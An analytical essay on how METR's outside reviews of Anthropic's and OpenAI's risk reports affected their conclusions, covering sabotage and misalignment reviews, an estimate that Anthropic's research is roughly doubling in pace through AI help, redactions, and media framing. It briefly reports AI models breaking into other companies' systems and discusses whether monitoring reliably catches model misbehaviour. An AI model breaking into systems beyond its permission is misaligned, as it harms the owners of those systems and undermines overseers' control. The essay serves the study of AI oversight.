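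The months-long delay in general release weakens the argument that a frontier developer has no time to wait for a reviewer. METR's March review took 29 days from start to publication, so Anthropic could have fitted a similar review into that period without delaying the release further.

| Case | Wording | Evidence | Stated conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 pilot | METR's open issues fell from 23 to 12 | Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure | Unchanged | Anthropic suggested changes to the training of later models |
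| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | METR removed eight issues after revisions | Small additions | Unchanged | No reported effect |
| Records shared with METR, August 2026 | Not applicable | Anthropic found a fourth break-in | Not applicable | Anthropic searched far more records and notified those affected |
| Misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Too late for the August report | Too late for the August report | Too late for the August report | No reported effect |
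| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI recorded its responses to recommendations | OpenAI changed its worst-case training | No reported change | No reported effect |

### Were the conclusions right, or just hard to change?

Anthropic may have kept its conclusions because they were correct. METR agreed with the 2025 and March 2026 conclusions after seeing confidential material. The blogger thezvi, an outside critic, similarly wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had been right to release the model with the safeguards it chose. But he also thought that the process behind the decision "is breaking down" and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for the next major model. These judgments are consistent, because a company can make a good decision by a bad method, particularly while its models are too weak for mistakes to matter much.

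The other possibility is that reviewers could not have changed the conclusions even if the conclusions had been wrong. By the time METR commented, customers were using the models, and a higher risk rating would have raised awkward questions about why Anthropic had released them. Anthropic kept the vague phrase "very low but not negligible" in 2025 after the discovery about training pressure, and again in 2026 after METR doubted both the tests for misaligned goals and the evidence that the model's abilities were limited.

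The unchanged conclusions are only weak evidence that reviewers are powerless, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic has had time to respond to three of METR's reviews, those of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. If one in ten of Anthropic's determinations is unsound, and the three reviewed are independent (a simplification, since two covered the same model), there is a 73% chance that all three were sound. Even a perfect reviewer should then have changed none of them. If reviewers were powerless, no change would be certain. The record is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if reviewers are powerless as if they are perfect.

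A reader who suspects that half of Anthropic's determinations are unsound should draw a stronger conclusion. On that assumption, the chance that all three were sound is 12.5%, so the same record favours the sceptical view by 8 to 1. Defenders and critics can therefore both be more or less satisfied by the same unchanged conclusions.

The higher misalignment rating in August counts against the most cynical version of the sceptical view, since Anthropic evidently can publish a less favourable conclusion than it did before. But it did so for new models and, as far as outsiders can tell, on its own initiative. Anthropic's response to a critical issue would be a better test, but METR found no such issue in October 2025 or March 2026.

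### What revision can hide

When a developer corrects a draft before publishing it, readers get a better report but lose information about how well the developer judges risk without help. They need that information because Anthropic isn't required to get outside review for most of its reports. If its first drafts tend to contain serious gaps, its unreviewed reports probably do too.

In 2025, METR published only the final version of its review and mentioned the earlier totals in a footnote. Readers could learn that there had once been six significant issues, but not what all of them were or how Anthropic had resolved them.

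METR did better in March 2026, when it published its reviews of both drafts and listed the removed issues in full. In May, it again published two versions and recommended that readers refer to the original.

Publishing both versions also lets readers check the reviewer. In the original March review, METR wrote that Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor enough in scale and training that the older model's good behaviour offered no strong reassurance. In the updated review, it said only that the differences were "plausibly" large enough, and it dropped a request for experimental evidence on the point. METR said it had changed the text of a few issues in case Anthropic had resolved part of the disagreement, which may well explain these changes. But a reader with only the later version would not know that METR had softened its criticism.

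The practice could make developers more reluctant to share rough drafts, which reviewers can improve most. A company could instead polish its report internally before any outsider saw it. Little would be lost, because the company would be doing more of the checking itself.

Readers also need the developer to publish the corrected report. In March, METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revised draft, though not necessarily word for word, and promised another review if other changes affected METR's opinions. Until a developer makes such an update, the public report differs from the version that was reviewed.

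## What happened when reviewers disagreed in public?

METR's clearest public disagreements with Anthropic have been about whether AI is speeding up the company's own research enough to be dangerous. If models help build better models, which then help even more, new abilities could appear faster than anyone can test them or prepare safeguards. METR criticised Anthropic's answer in May 2026 and again on 5 November, when it also published a separate study of how fast the company was improving its models.

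### The employee survey

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent research that those tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees that METR had already criticised in March.

Anthropic gave METR private material for the review that included the survey questions. On the question METR considered most important, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% would have had to choose the same answer as those who put it at 45%. If all 16 had thought 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that everyone considered it unlikely, but few people would call a 45% chance "very low".

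The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR called these issues and the small number of respondents minor. It had stronger doubts about whether employees could judge such abilities accurately at all. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's own estimates. It was especially sceptical of their guesses about what a model they had barely used might do with better tools.

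Anthropic also made a mistake in summarising the results. After sending direct messages to the five employees whose first answers had been more worrying, it reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly said so. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR suggested a more accurate summary, in which 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer the question.

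The one answer out of 16 mattered because it came from someone whose first response had been worrying, and because Anthropic had claimed that the group was unanimous. Readers of the public report could not have noticed the mistake. METR could, but only because Anthropic supplied the information. This is therefore evidence that reviewers catch honest errors, but not that they would catch a concealed one.

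Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for every other field because it assumed that models would automate AI research before they automated dangerous work in fields such as biology. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted Anthropic to support it with evidence. METR said that it lacked the expertise to investigate the point itself.

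METR also objected that Anthropic had asked only whether the model could automate research completely. If AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress might speed up enormously even if people still chose what to investigate. Six months later, the dispute centred on that possibility.

### Why METR still accepted the conclusion

METR judged each step of Anthropic's case separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but was "Uncertain" whether this was enough to call the risk low. It still agreed with the final claim that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low.

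METR could conclude that the risk was very low because it had evidence that Anthropic had not used. It had measured how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete on its own, and had seen early results from MirrorCode, another test of the model's abilities. Customers had also been using the model for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had privately sent METR more information, including benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this helpful but still needed the outside evidence to reach its conclusion.

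METR wrote that without that evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more, and that it would have graded some issues as critical if the company could not provide enough. It graded no issues as critical in this review. The grading therefore depended partly on facts that Anthropic had not put in its report, some of which did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

This makes the review easy to misread, because a developer that reaches a correct conclusion by a poor argument can avoid a "critical" grade. METR's agreement with the conclusion gives some reassurance that Opus 4.6 was not dangerous. But METR also judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that judgement is more relevant to whether Anthropic could have recognised a dangerous model before releasing it.

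Anthropic could veto this review, as it could in March, but it redacted nothing. METR sent it a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished versions on 27 April. In the version that allowed for Anthropic's expected revisions, METR removed only two issues and kept the doubts about the 50% answer and partial automation. One of the removed issues was the missing answer, which Anthropic could correct with a sentence.

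METR recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also suggested that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently its algorithms turned computing power into better models. The need for such measures was growing because METR could check a claim about Opus 4.6 against months of public experience, but couldn't do that for a model that Anthropic used only for its own research.

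### Was the pace already close to double?

In July, METR's staff disagreed about how much AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding tools alone must have more than doubled the researchers' effective output. He assumed that a line of code was as valuable and as concise as before, which may not be true of code written by AI. He also noted that others at METR disagreed and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no second person had.

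Kwa was estimating researchers' output, which can double without doubling the pace at which models improve. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for enough chips to run them, and all ten may fail.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said Claude wrote a large majority of the code it merged into its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as less confident than before, because the models now scored near the top of the company's best tests.

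The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

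Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well below the threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reported. An outsider with only the public version could not have reached that conclusion, so private access made a clear difference here.

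The blogger thezvi had complained in August that Anthropic sometimes conceded a version of an objection in its report but left its conclusion unchanged. According to Brinsa, Anthropic did the same in the private version, where it admitted that it might have passed a factor of two but did not treat the threshold as crossed.

### The early-warning threshold

In its 5 November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but disagreed about whether those models might have crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

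This appears to be the policy's test of whether the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic compared its own acceleration with a factor of two in the August report. Ajeya Cotra of METR also wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already, in a comment quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

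METR's two conclusions are consistent, because a company could double its pace of research while people still directed the work and its models were too limited to cause a catastrophe. The doubling is useful as an early warning only if it comes before the danger, and METR objected that Anthropic might have missed that warning.

Passing the doubling test is also one way to meet the threshold that can make external review compulsory if the public version of the report is significantly redacted. If Anthropic had concluded in August that its July models passed, it might have had to put the whole report through the full review process. It let METR review this section anyway, so there is little reason to think it chose its estimate to avoid scrutiny. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 could have determined whether a full review was required, and Anthropic itself decided whether the models passed.

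### How METR measured acceleration

METR based its review partly on a much larger investigation, which it published the same day as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for that investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR used them mostly for data analysis.

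The reviewers studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive matters. Anthropic refused a few requests for data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

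METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. If the scores had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, a doubled pace would be 20 points a year.

It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a log scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. An estimate of 1.9 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had not crossed a threshold of two.

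The interval also leaves out some important uncertainties. According to Brinsa, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the case for acceleration far more than the second.

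Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in Anthropic's pace. As thezvi acknowledges, someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three recent unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR dated each model from when most employees could use it.

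Most of METR's team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a gradable result) about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and that its staff still disagreed among themselves.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI's help. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in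 late 2025.

That guess shows how reasonable people could disagree about the threshold. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, which is short of doubling it. But the pace has still doubled for reasons that include AI, and that is closer to the test in Anthropic's policy. In August, the company told the public that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast, which answers the narrower question of whether AI alone has doubled the pace.

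Anthropic's employees reported much higher productivity figures in informal polls on the company's internal messaging system. They said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR was right to treat these answers as very loose evidence, since it had criticised Anthropic's survey in May.

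The estimates are easy to confuse because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 times | Employees' impressions of their own productivity in October 2026 | Anthropic staff, as The Indian Express reported |
| More than 2 times | Researchers' effective output, inferred from the amount of code they merged | Kwa |
| 1.97 times | Acceleration implied by one indicator in Anthropic's private August report | METR, as Brinsa reported |
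| At least 1.5 times | Speed-up stated in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September | Anthropic, as thezvi reported |
| 1.9 times | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, using Anthropic's models | METR |
| 1.4 times | The same growth, using models from all developers | METR, as Bot Mutiny reported |
| About 2 times | Overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026 | Most of METR's team |

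METR's figure could also be too low. METR warned that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world effects, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the study's opening. But METR also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later pace look more impressive.

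The METR team does not seem to have set out to prove that research was accelerating, which counts against the suspicion that it was looking for bad news. METR wrote that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress had depended on ever more computing power. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

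### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Readers could see the benchmark trend but not all the reasons METR believed it reflected a real change in the pace of research. The published estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the trend alone could not establish a doubling. According to thezvi, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had found no evidence of a limit on chips, data or ideas that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months. But it said its understanding had changed several times as it learned more, and readers can't tell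 what changed it.

METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its own staff nor Anthropic's knew quite how to combine them. This makes the redactions more damaging, because a second opinion is worth much more when the evidence is ambiguous. If the evidence had pointed clearly one way, another expert would probably have read it as METR did. METR acknowledged that the public now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

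Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic founder in charge of carrying out its safety policy, replied the same day. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to measure. He said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He described this as a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

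His argument has some force, because a detailed account of which methods had doubled a leading company's pace would be useful to its competitors, some of whom might have weaker safeguards. But that is only a reason not to publish the evidence, and Anthropic could have shown the full report to a second group of experts under a duty of confidentiality. The redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial advantage, so outsiders can't tell how much it removed for safety rather than profit.

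In his statement, McCandlish did not respond to METR's finding that the August report had understated the acceleration. That was the criticism most directly about Anthropic's honesty with the public, and the company could have addressed it without revealing how it trained its models.

### How others reacted

Cotra went further than METR's review. METR wrote that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, while she wrote in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. The statements concern different dates, and the pace may have increased in between, but a reader who saw only her comment might have thought METR was more certain than it was.

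thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and said he would have liked fewer redactions, but would accept them if they were the price of getting a report at all. He was surprised mainly that other people were surprised, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that AI was accelerating their work. He also supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the United States Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then see the full report even if its competitors could not.

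Brinsa was more critical of the arrangement, under which METR controlled its methods and conclusions but Anthropic controlled the evidence. The Indian Express reported that some AI safety researchers and commentators found Anthropic's position contradictory because it called for the industry to slow down while accelerating its own work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that call in September, during METR's investigation.

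Anthropic's willingness to publish the main finding is weaker evidence of candour than it may seem. The news that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before might alarm people worried about safety, but it might also delight investors, and the company was preparing to sell its shares to the public later in November. The claim that its August report had been misleading was less welcome to both groups, so Anthropic deserves more credit for letting METR publish it.

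### What Anthropic did next

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in the stock-market filing quoted by Zinner that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. If Anthropic had chosen a random day in the six months after its August report, the chance of landing in those five days would have been only about 3%. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, but METR's criticism is not the only alternative. Anthropic had the underlying data before METR did, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to tell investors what it knows. Anthropic had also read METR's full report before publication, so any influence the report had probably began before 5 November.

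Anthropic based the declaration on its overall progress and its forecasts, so the declaration did not amount to accepting what METR had said about July. Only a day earlier, the company had not considered even Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, to have met the threshold. It seems to have conceded that its research was accelerating enough to matter, but not that it had missed the warning in the summer.

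McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking. Anthropic said where it stood against its policy in the filing, but it does not seem to have published the full analysis yet, so outsiders still can't compare its reasoning with METR's.

It is less clear whether the findings affected how Anthropic trains or releases models. Later in November, Mathur reported that Anthropic had pushed its next model back to January, but the timing alone does not show that METR contributed to the delay. The terms of METR's work did not require Anthropic to slow down, add a safeguard or explain why it had done neither.

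November still gives defenders of non-binding review better evidence than any earlier case. METR found a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately, and published the finding using the company's own name for the threshold. The press covered it widely, and the Associated Press brought it to people who don't read risk reports. Anthropic changed its formal position within a week. Even if METR caused only part of that change, the company could no longer tell the public that it was below a factor of two without explaining why METR disagreed.

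The lack of a veto may even have helped METR be frank about its uncertainty. Its team disagreed, its estimates covered a wide range, and its conclusion about July was only that a crossing was plausible. A reviewer that could block a model would have had to reduce this to a yes or a no, perhaps under threat of a lawsuit. But a regulator could handle the same uncertainty by setting the threshold lower, or by requiring extra safeguards whenever a crossing was plausible. Under Anthropic's policy, the company decides how to treat a doubtful case.

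Critics can point out that readers of the August report waited 83 days to learn that Anthropic had privately thought it might have passed a factor of two. During that time, Anthropic finished training Model 4 and possibly Model 3. If research was accelerating, the company's models could have been helping to build their successors while the public had only the more reassuring version of the estimate.

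## Do companies, the press and the public read more into reviews than reviewers wrote?

Anthropic hopes the public will take its reviewers' judgements seriously, but it also writes in its policy on external review that "we are approaching it as an experiment". The experiment could go wrong in two ways. A company or newspaper could make a review sound more favourable than it was, which anyone can check by comparing their account with the review. Readers could also trust a determination more than the review justifies, even after reading an accurate summary, and someone would have to ask them to find that out.

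### How developers described their reviews

When Anthropic released its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it announced that METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team had each reviewed the report. Anthropic wrote, "Both reviews ultimately endorse our assessment of the level of risk," but added that they raised doubts about the argument and evidence in some places. It linked to both reviews and said it largely agreed with them but did not endorse every concern.

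The announcement's summary was mostly fair, but it understated METR's doubts. METR (2025) wrote that its main disagreement had slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion. It also thought Anthropic might have been overconfident about how reliably monitoring would catch bad behaviour. Someone who read only the announcement would have thought METR doubted the supporting argument but not the conclusion.

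The two organisations also described the risk differently: Anthropic called it "very low, but not fully negligible", while METR said it agreed with Anthropic that the risk "is low". METR may have meant nothing by omitting "very", but Anthropic later treated the two as different ratings when it moved from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. If METR omitted the word deliberately in 2025, Anthropic claimed slightly more support than it had. In March 2026, METR avoided the ambiguity by repeating Anthropic's full phrase, "very low but not negligible".

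A hurried reader might also have counted two endorsements, although one came from Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic clearly labelled that review as internal.

Anthropic credited the pilot with more effect than METR did. It said the drafting process and the work with both review teams "supported changes" in how it trained models, which were intended to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. METR had only called the company's suggested steps promising. Anthropic knows more about its own training than METR does and may well be right, but its statement is the only evidence readers have.

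OpenAI's account of its outside assessments is harder to check. In its 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI said it hoped to "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". It also promised to explain how outside assessments "have shaped deployment decisions", but none of its examples describes an assessment changing a release decision. Assessors' advice changed how OpenAI trained worst-case versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, experts tried their own biological scenarios and scored how much the models helped, and OpenAI included the results in its overall assessment. Both exercises may have influenced the people deciding on the releases, but many readers would expect "shaped" to mean a more definite effect.

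OpenAI did keep one important caveat by acknowledging that it had rejected some of the assessors' recommendations.

Readers may never see an assessor's own version, however. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published with the post, assessors need written approval before they publish, and both the contract's terms and work based on unreleased models count as confidential information. One excerpt relaxes the duty of confidentiality for academic work on a model that is on general release. Before general release, OpenAI can both summarise an assessment in its system card and decide whether the assessor may publish a longer account. Anthropic's summary of the pilot is easier to trust because readers could open METR's review with one click.

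The industry's vocabulary may also lead people to expect agreement. The Frontier Model Forum uses "confirmation" for assessments that check whether a developer's conclusions have enough support, and OpenAI wrote that it had asked its assessors to focus on "confirmation of the claims". METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's case on automated research was an assessment of this kind, yet METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. A reader who hears that a company commissioned a "confirmatory assessment" could easily assume that the assessor confirmed the company's conclusions.

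### How the press and commentators described them

Some coverage has made reviews sound more alarming than they were. Foxxe Labs covered METR's March 2026 review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in an article titled *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review*. The article opened by saying that METR had found three "major safety issues", including that the model had knowingly supported chemical weapons development during tests. In its executive summary, METR did not mention chemical weapons, described the misbehaviour it had noticed as "low-severity", and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Foxxe Labs is a minor website, so its article is poor evidence of how the press covers reviews. But people who saw only the headline would have thought that METR disagreed with Anthropic about the danger.

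A short summary of a review can be accurate but incomplete. In November 2026, thezvi headed his discussion of a METR review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which includes both the criticism and the agreement. The heading omits that the agreement might rest on little work, since METR had called its October review of the misalignment section relatively lightweight.

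METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best test of press coverage because so many people wrote about it. NDTV and ETV Bharat ran the same news story, so they count as one reading of the study. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez opened by calling the study possibly the scariest AI report she had ever seen, but she kept most of METR's main caveats.

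| What METR wrote | How others reported it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | NDTV opened with "around twice as quickly" and gave the limit on tasks later | The caveat survived, but lower in the story |
| METR's staff disagreed among themselves, and redactions limited what they could explain | NDTV reported both | Nothing important |
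| Employees put their productivity gain at about 12 times in informal polls | The Indian Express said that the figure was self-reported and came from informal polls | Nothing important |
| METR "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" | The Indian Express quoted this under the label "No bottlenecks" | In the label, a lack of evidence became a finding |
| METR would not be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times | thezvi labelled the range "CI", the usual abbreviation for a confidence interval, and Rodriguez wrote "anywhere between 1.3 and 3" | A rough judgement became a statistical interval or a pair of limits |
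| Readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal | Rodriguez repeated the warning and said that Anthropic had redacted most of the convincing evidence | Nothing important |

The caveats survived better than a sceptic might have predicted. The Indian Express, for example, reported that human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as assistants. Most of the distortion was in labels and headings, which unfortunately reach people who read no further. One of Rodriguez's headings was "AI is now building AI twice as fast", but METR had estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

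Rodriguez also illustrated a year of doubled progress with AI's part in settling an 87-year-old mathematical problem, and wrote that this was what METR meant. The example is vivid, but METR's estimate came largely from benchmark scores. Readers who judge the estimate by how impressive they find the example might wrongly dismiss the estimate or give it too much credit.

Something similar happened to an earlier METR study, although it was research and not a review. METR measured AI models by how long their tasks would take a human expert and drew a trend line through six years of results. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, people widely took the trend as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years, although the study had little to do with that question. The article does not count the misreadings,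 so "widely" is its author's impression. The November study also offered a simple number and a steep line, which people may remember after they have forgotten the conditions attached.

Some journalists expected a great deal from reviews before reading one. In August, The Next Web listed three things that would "settle" the questions about Anthropic's new risk report, with external review first. It also wrote that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could demand an "outside audit", but under its policy Anthropic promises a commentary on the report's evidence and reasoning. METR has since published two reviews of parts of that report, but they have settled little. One was lightweight, and readers can't see much of the evidence behind the other.

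### Did the reviews change what people believe?

An accurate summary doesn't show that anyone believed it. The best available signs that beliefs changed after the November study are reports by commentators. Rodriguez wrote that it had changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. thezvi wrote that it had moved "many towards shorter timelines", but that his own views had changed only slightly because he had already made the major changes.

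Neither writer counted the people who changed their minds or asked them what they had believed before. These people were probably specialists who follow METR closely. They changed their minds about how fast AI is improving, not about whether Anthropic's risk determinations deserve trust. METR had found that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, so a careful reader should have trusted that report less, but might have trusted Anthropic more in general because it let METR publish the finding.

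If reviews mainly added credibility, readers would trust a determination more after any favourable review, whether thorough or hasty. To test this, researchers could give people the same risk report and tell a randomly chosen half that an outside reviewer had spent two months in the company's records before agreeing with it. They could tell the others that the reviewer had read the public version in an afternoon. With the illustrative false-agreement rates used earlier, 40% for a thorough reviewer and 90% for a hasty one, the first group's estimate of the chance that the determination was unsound should fall from 10% to about 4.5%, and the second group's only to about 9.5%. If both groups' estimates fell to 4.5%, the hasty review would have raised trust as much as the thorough one.

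Even people who want to respond to quality may struggle to judge it. At a workshop in October 2024, Lama Ahmad, who worked on outside testing at OpenAI, said it was hard to build trust without clear frameworks setting out which evaluators were trustworthy "and in what areas" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Even a good reviewer may be trustworthy only in some areas. METR specialises in what AI agents can do, and in May 2026 it said it lacked the expertise to judge one of Anthropic's assumptions about biology and other fields. A reader who trusts METR on automated research could easily extend that trust to Anthropic's case on biological weapons, which METR did not review in the August report.

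The Frontier Model Forum adds that evaluators lack common technical standards, so their results are hard to compare. It still expects that repeating a developer's tests can "build stakeholder confidence". That confidence would be justified if the tests were good and repeating them could have produced a different result.

News stories can help readers decide how much to trust a reviewer's conclusion by describing how the reviewer worked. NDTV reported that METR takes no payment from AI companies, that it had about 11 weeks of data and interviews, and that Anthropic had redacted the result. Each of these facts is much more useful than the word "independent" alone, which is common in descriptions of METR.

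### Reviews in arguments about regulation

People have used voluntary arrangements to argue for binding rules, although some sceptics fear that voluntary review will delay such rules. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (August 2026) urged the United States Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, which would license outside organisations to check developers' safety frameworks. They argued that the public knew about recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies had chosen to disclose them.

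This point is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Freedman and Hadfield themselves report that Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's models broke into, had noticed suspicious activity, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the incident secret. Anthropic found its cases months later in its own records.

Freedman and Hadfield's article was mainly about incidents that companies disclosed voluntarily, but they also pointed to existing voluntary reviewers. They named METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio among the organisations that already had much of the necessary expertise, and concluded that only a system requiring independent evaluation was missing. On this argument, voluntary reviews have made mandatory ones more practical. They also hoped that verification would become a "trusted signal", as financial audits have. A government licence might make a reviewer's agreement even more persuasive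 to the public, which would make careless reviews more harmful.

In its policy, Anthropic suggests voluntary standards for "the shorter run" and does not present voluntary review as a replacement for law. It would prefer that third parties eventually judge developers' safety arguments, possibly through national regulation. A critic could reply that voluntary standards may last a long time if everyone finds them comfortable.

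After METR published its November study, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic called the work "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea", ETV Bharat reported. He meant the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already agreed to accept, so he was using one voluntary arrangement to support another. He did not say whether the study made a law more or less necessary.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have cited external reviews in the company's defence when he answered criticism of a leaked draft bill that it had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. According to thezvi's summary, the actions Amodei listed included California's SB 53, the delayed release of Mythos and Anthropic's "extensive reports and cards", but not external reviews. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic values reviews mainly for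 fending off regulation, because he may have had better examples.

Advocates cite external review arrangements to try to persuade people, but a citation is not evidence that anyone was persuaded. Showing that a review helped or hindered a law would take stronger evidence, such as a legislator citing the review as a reason for changing position.

### Critics can quote the caveats too

Defenders of published review have a good reply to the charge that it produces unearned trust. A reviewer who publishes reservations gives the developer's critics better material than they could have found alone, and a company that wanted only praise could have chosen a reviewer less likely to criticize it. METR wrote in its May 2026 summary, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". The same criticism would have been much easier to dismiss from an outsider who had not seen Anthropic's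 private evidence.

Anthropic could have quoted the same summary, since METR also agreed that the risk was very low. METR makes selective quotation harder by putting its agreement and objection close together, as it did in the opening sentence of its November review of the section on automated research. It also put a statement about redactions above the executive summaries of its October and November reviews. In the study of Anthropic's pace, METR used that statement to disclose how much evidence was missing, so journalists saw the main caveat before the main finding.

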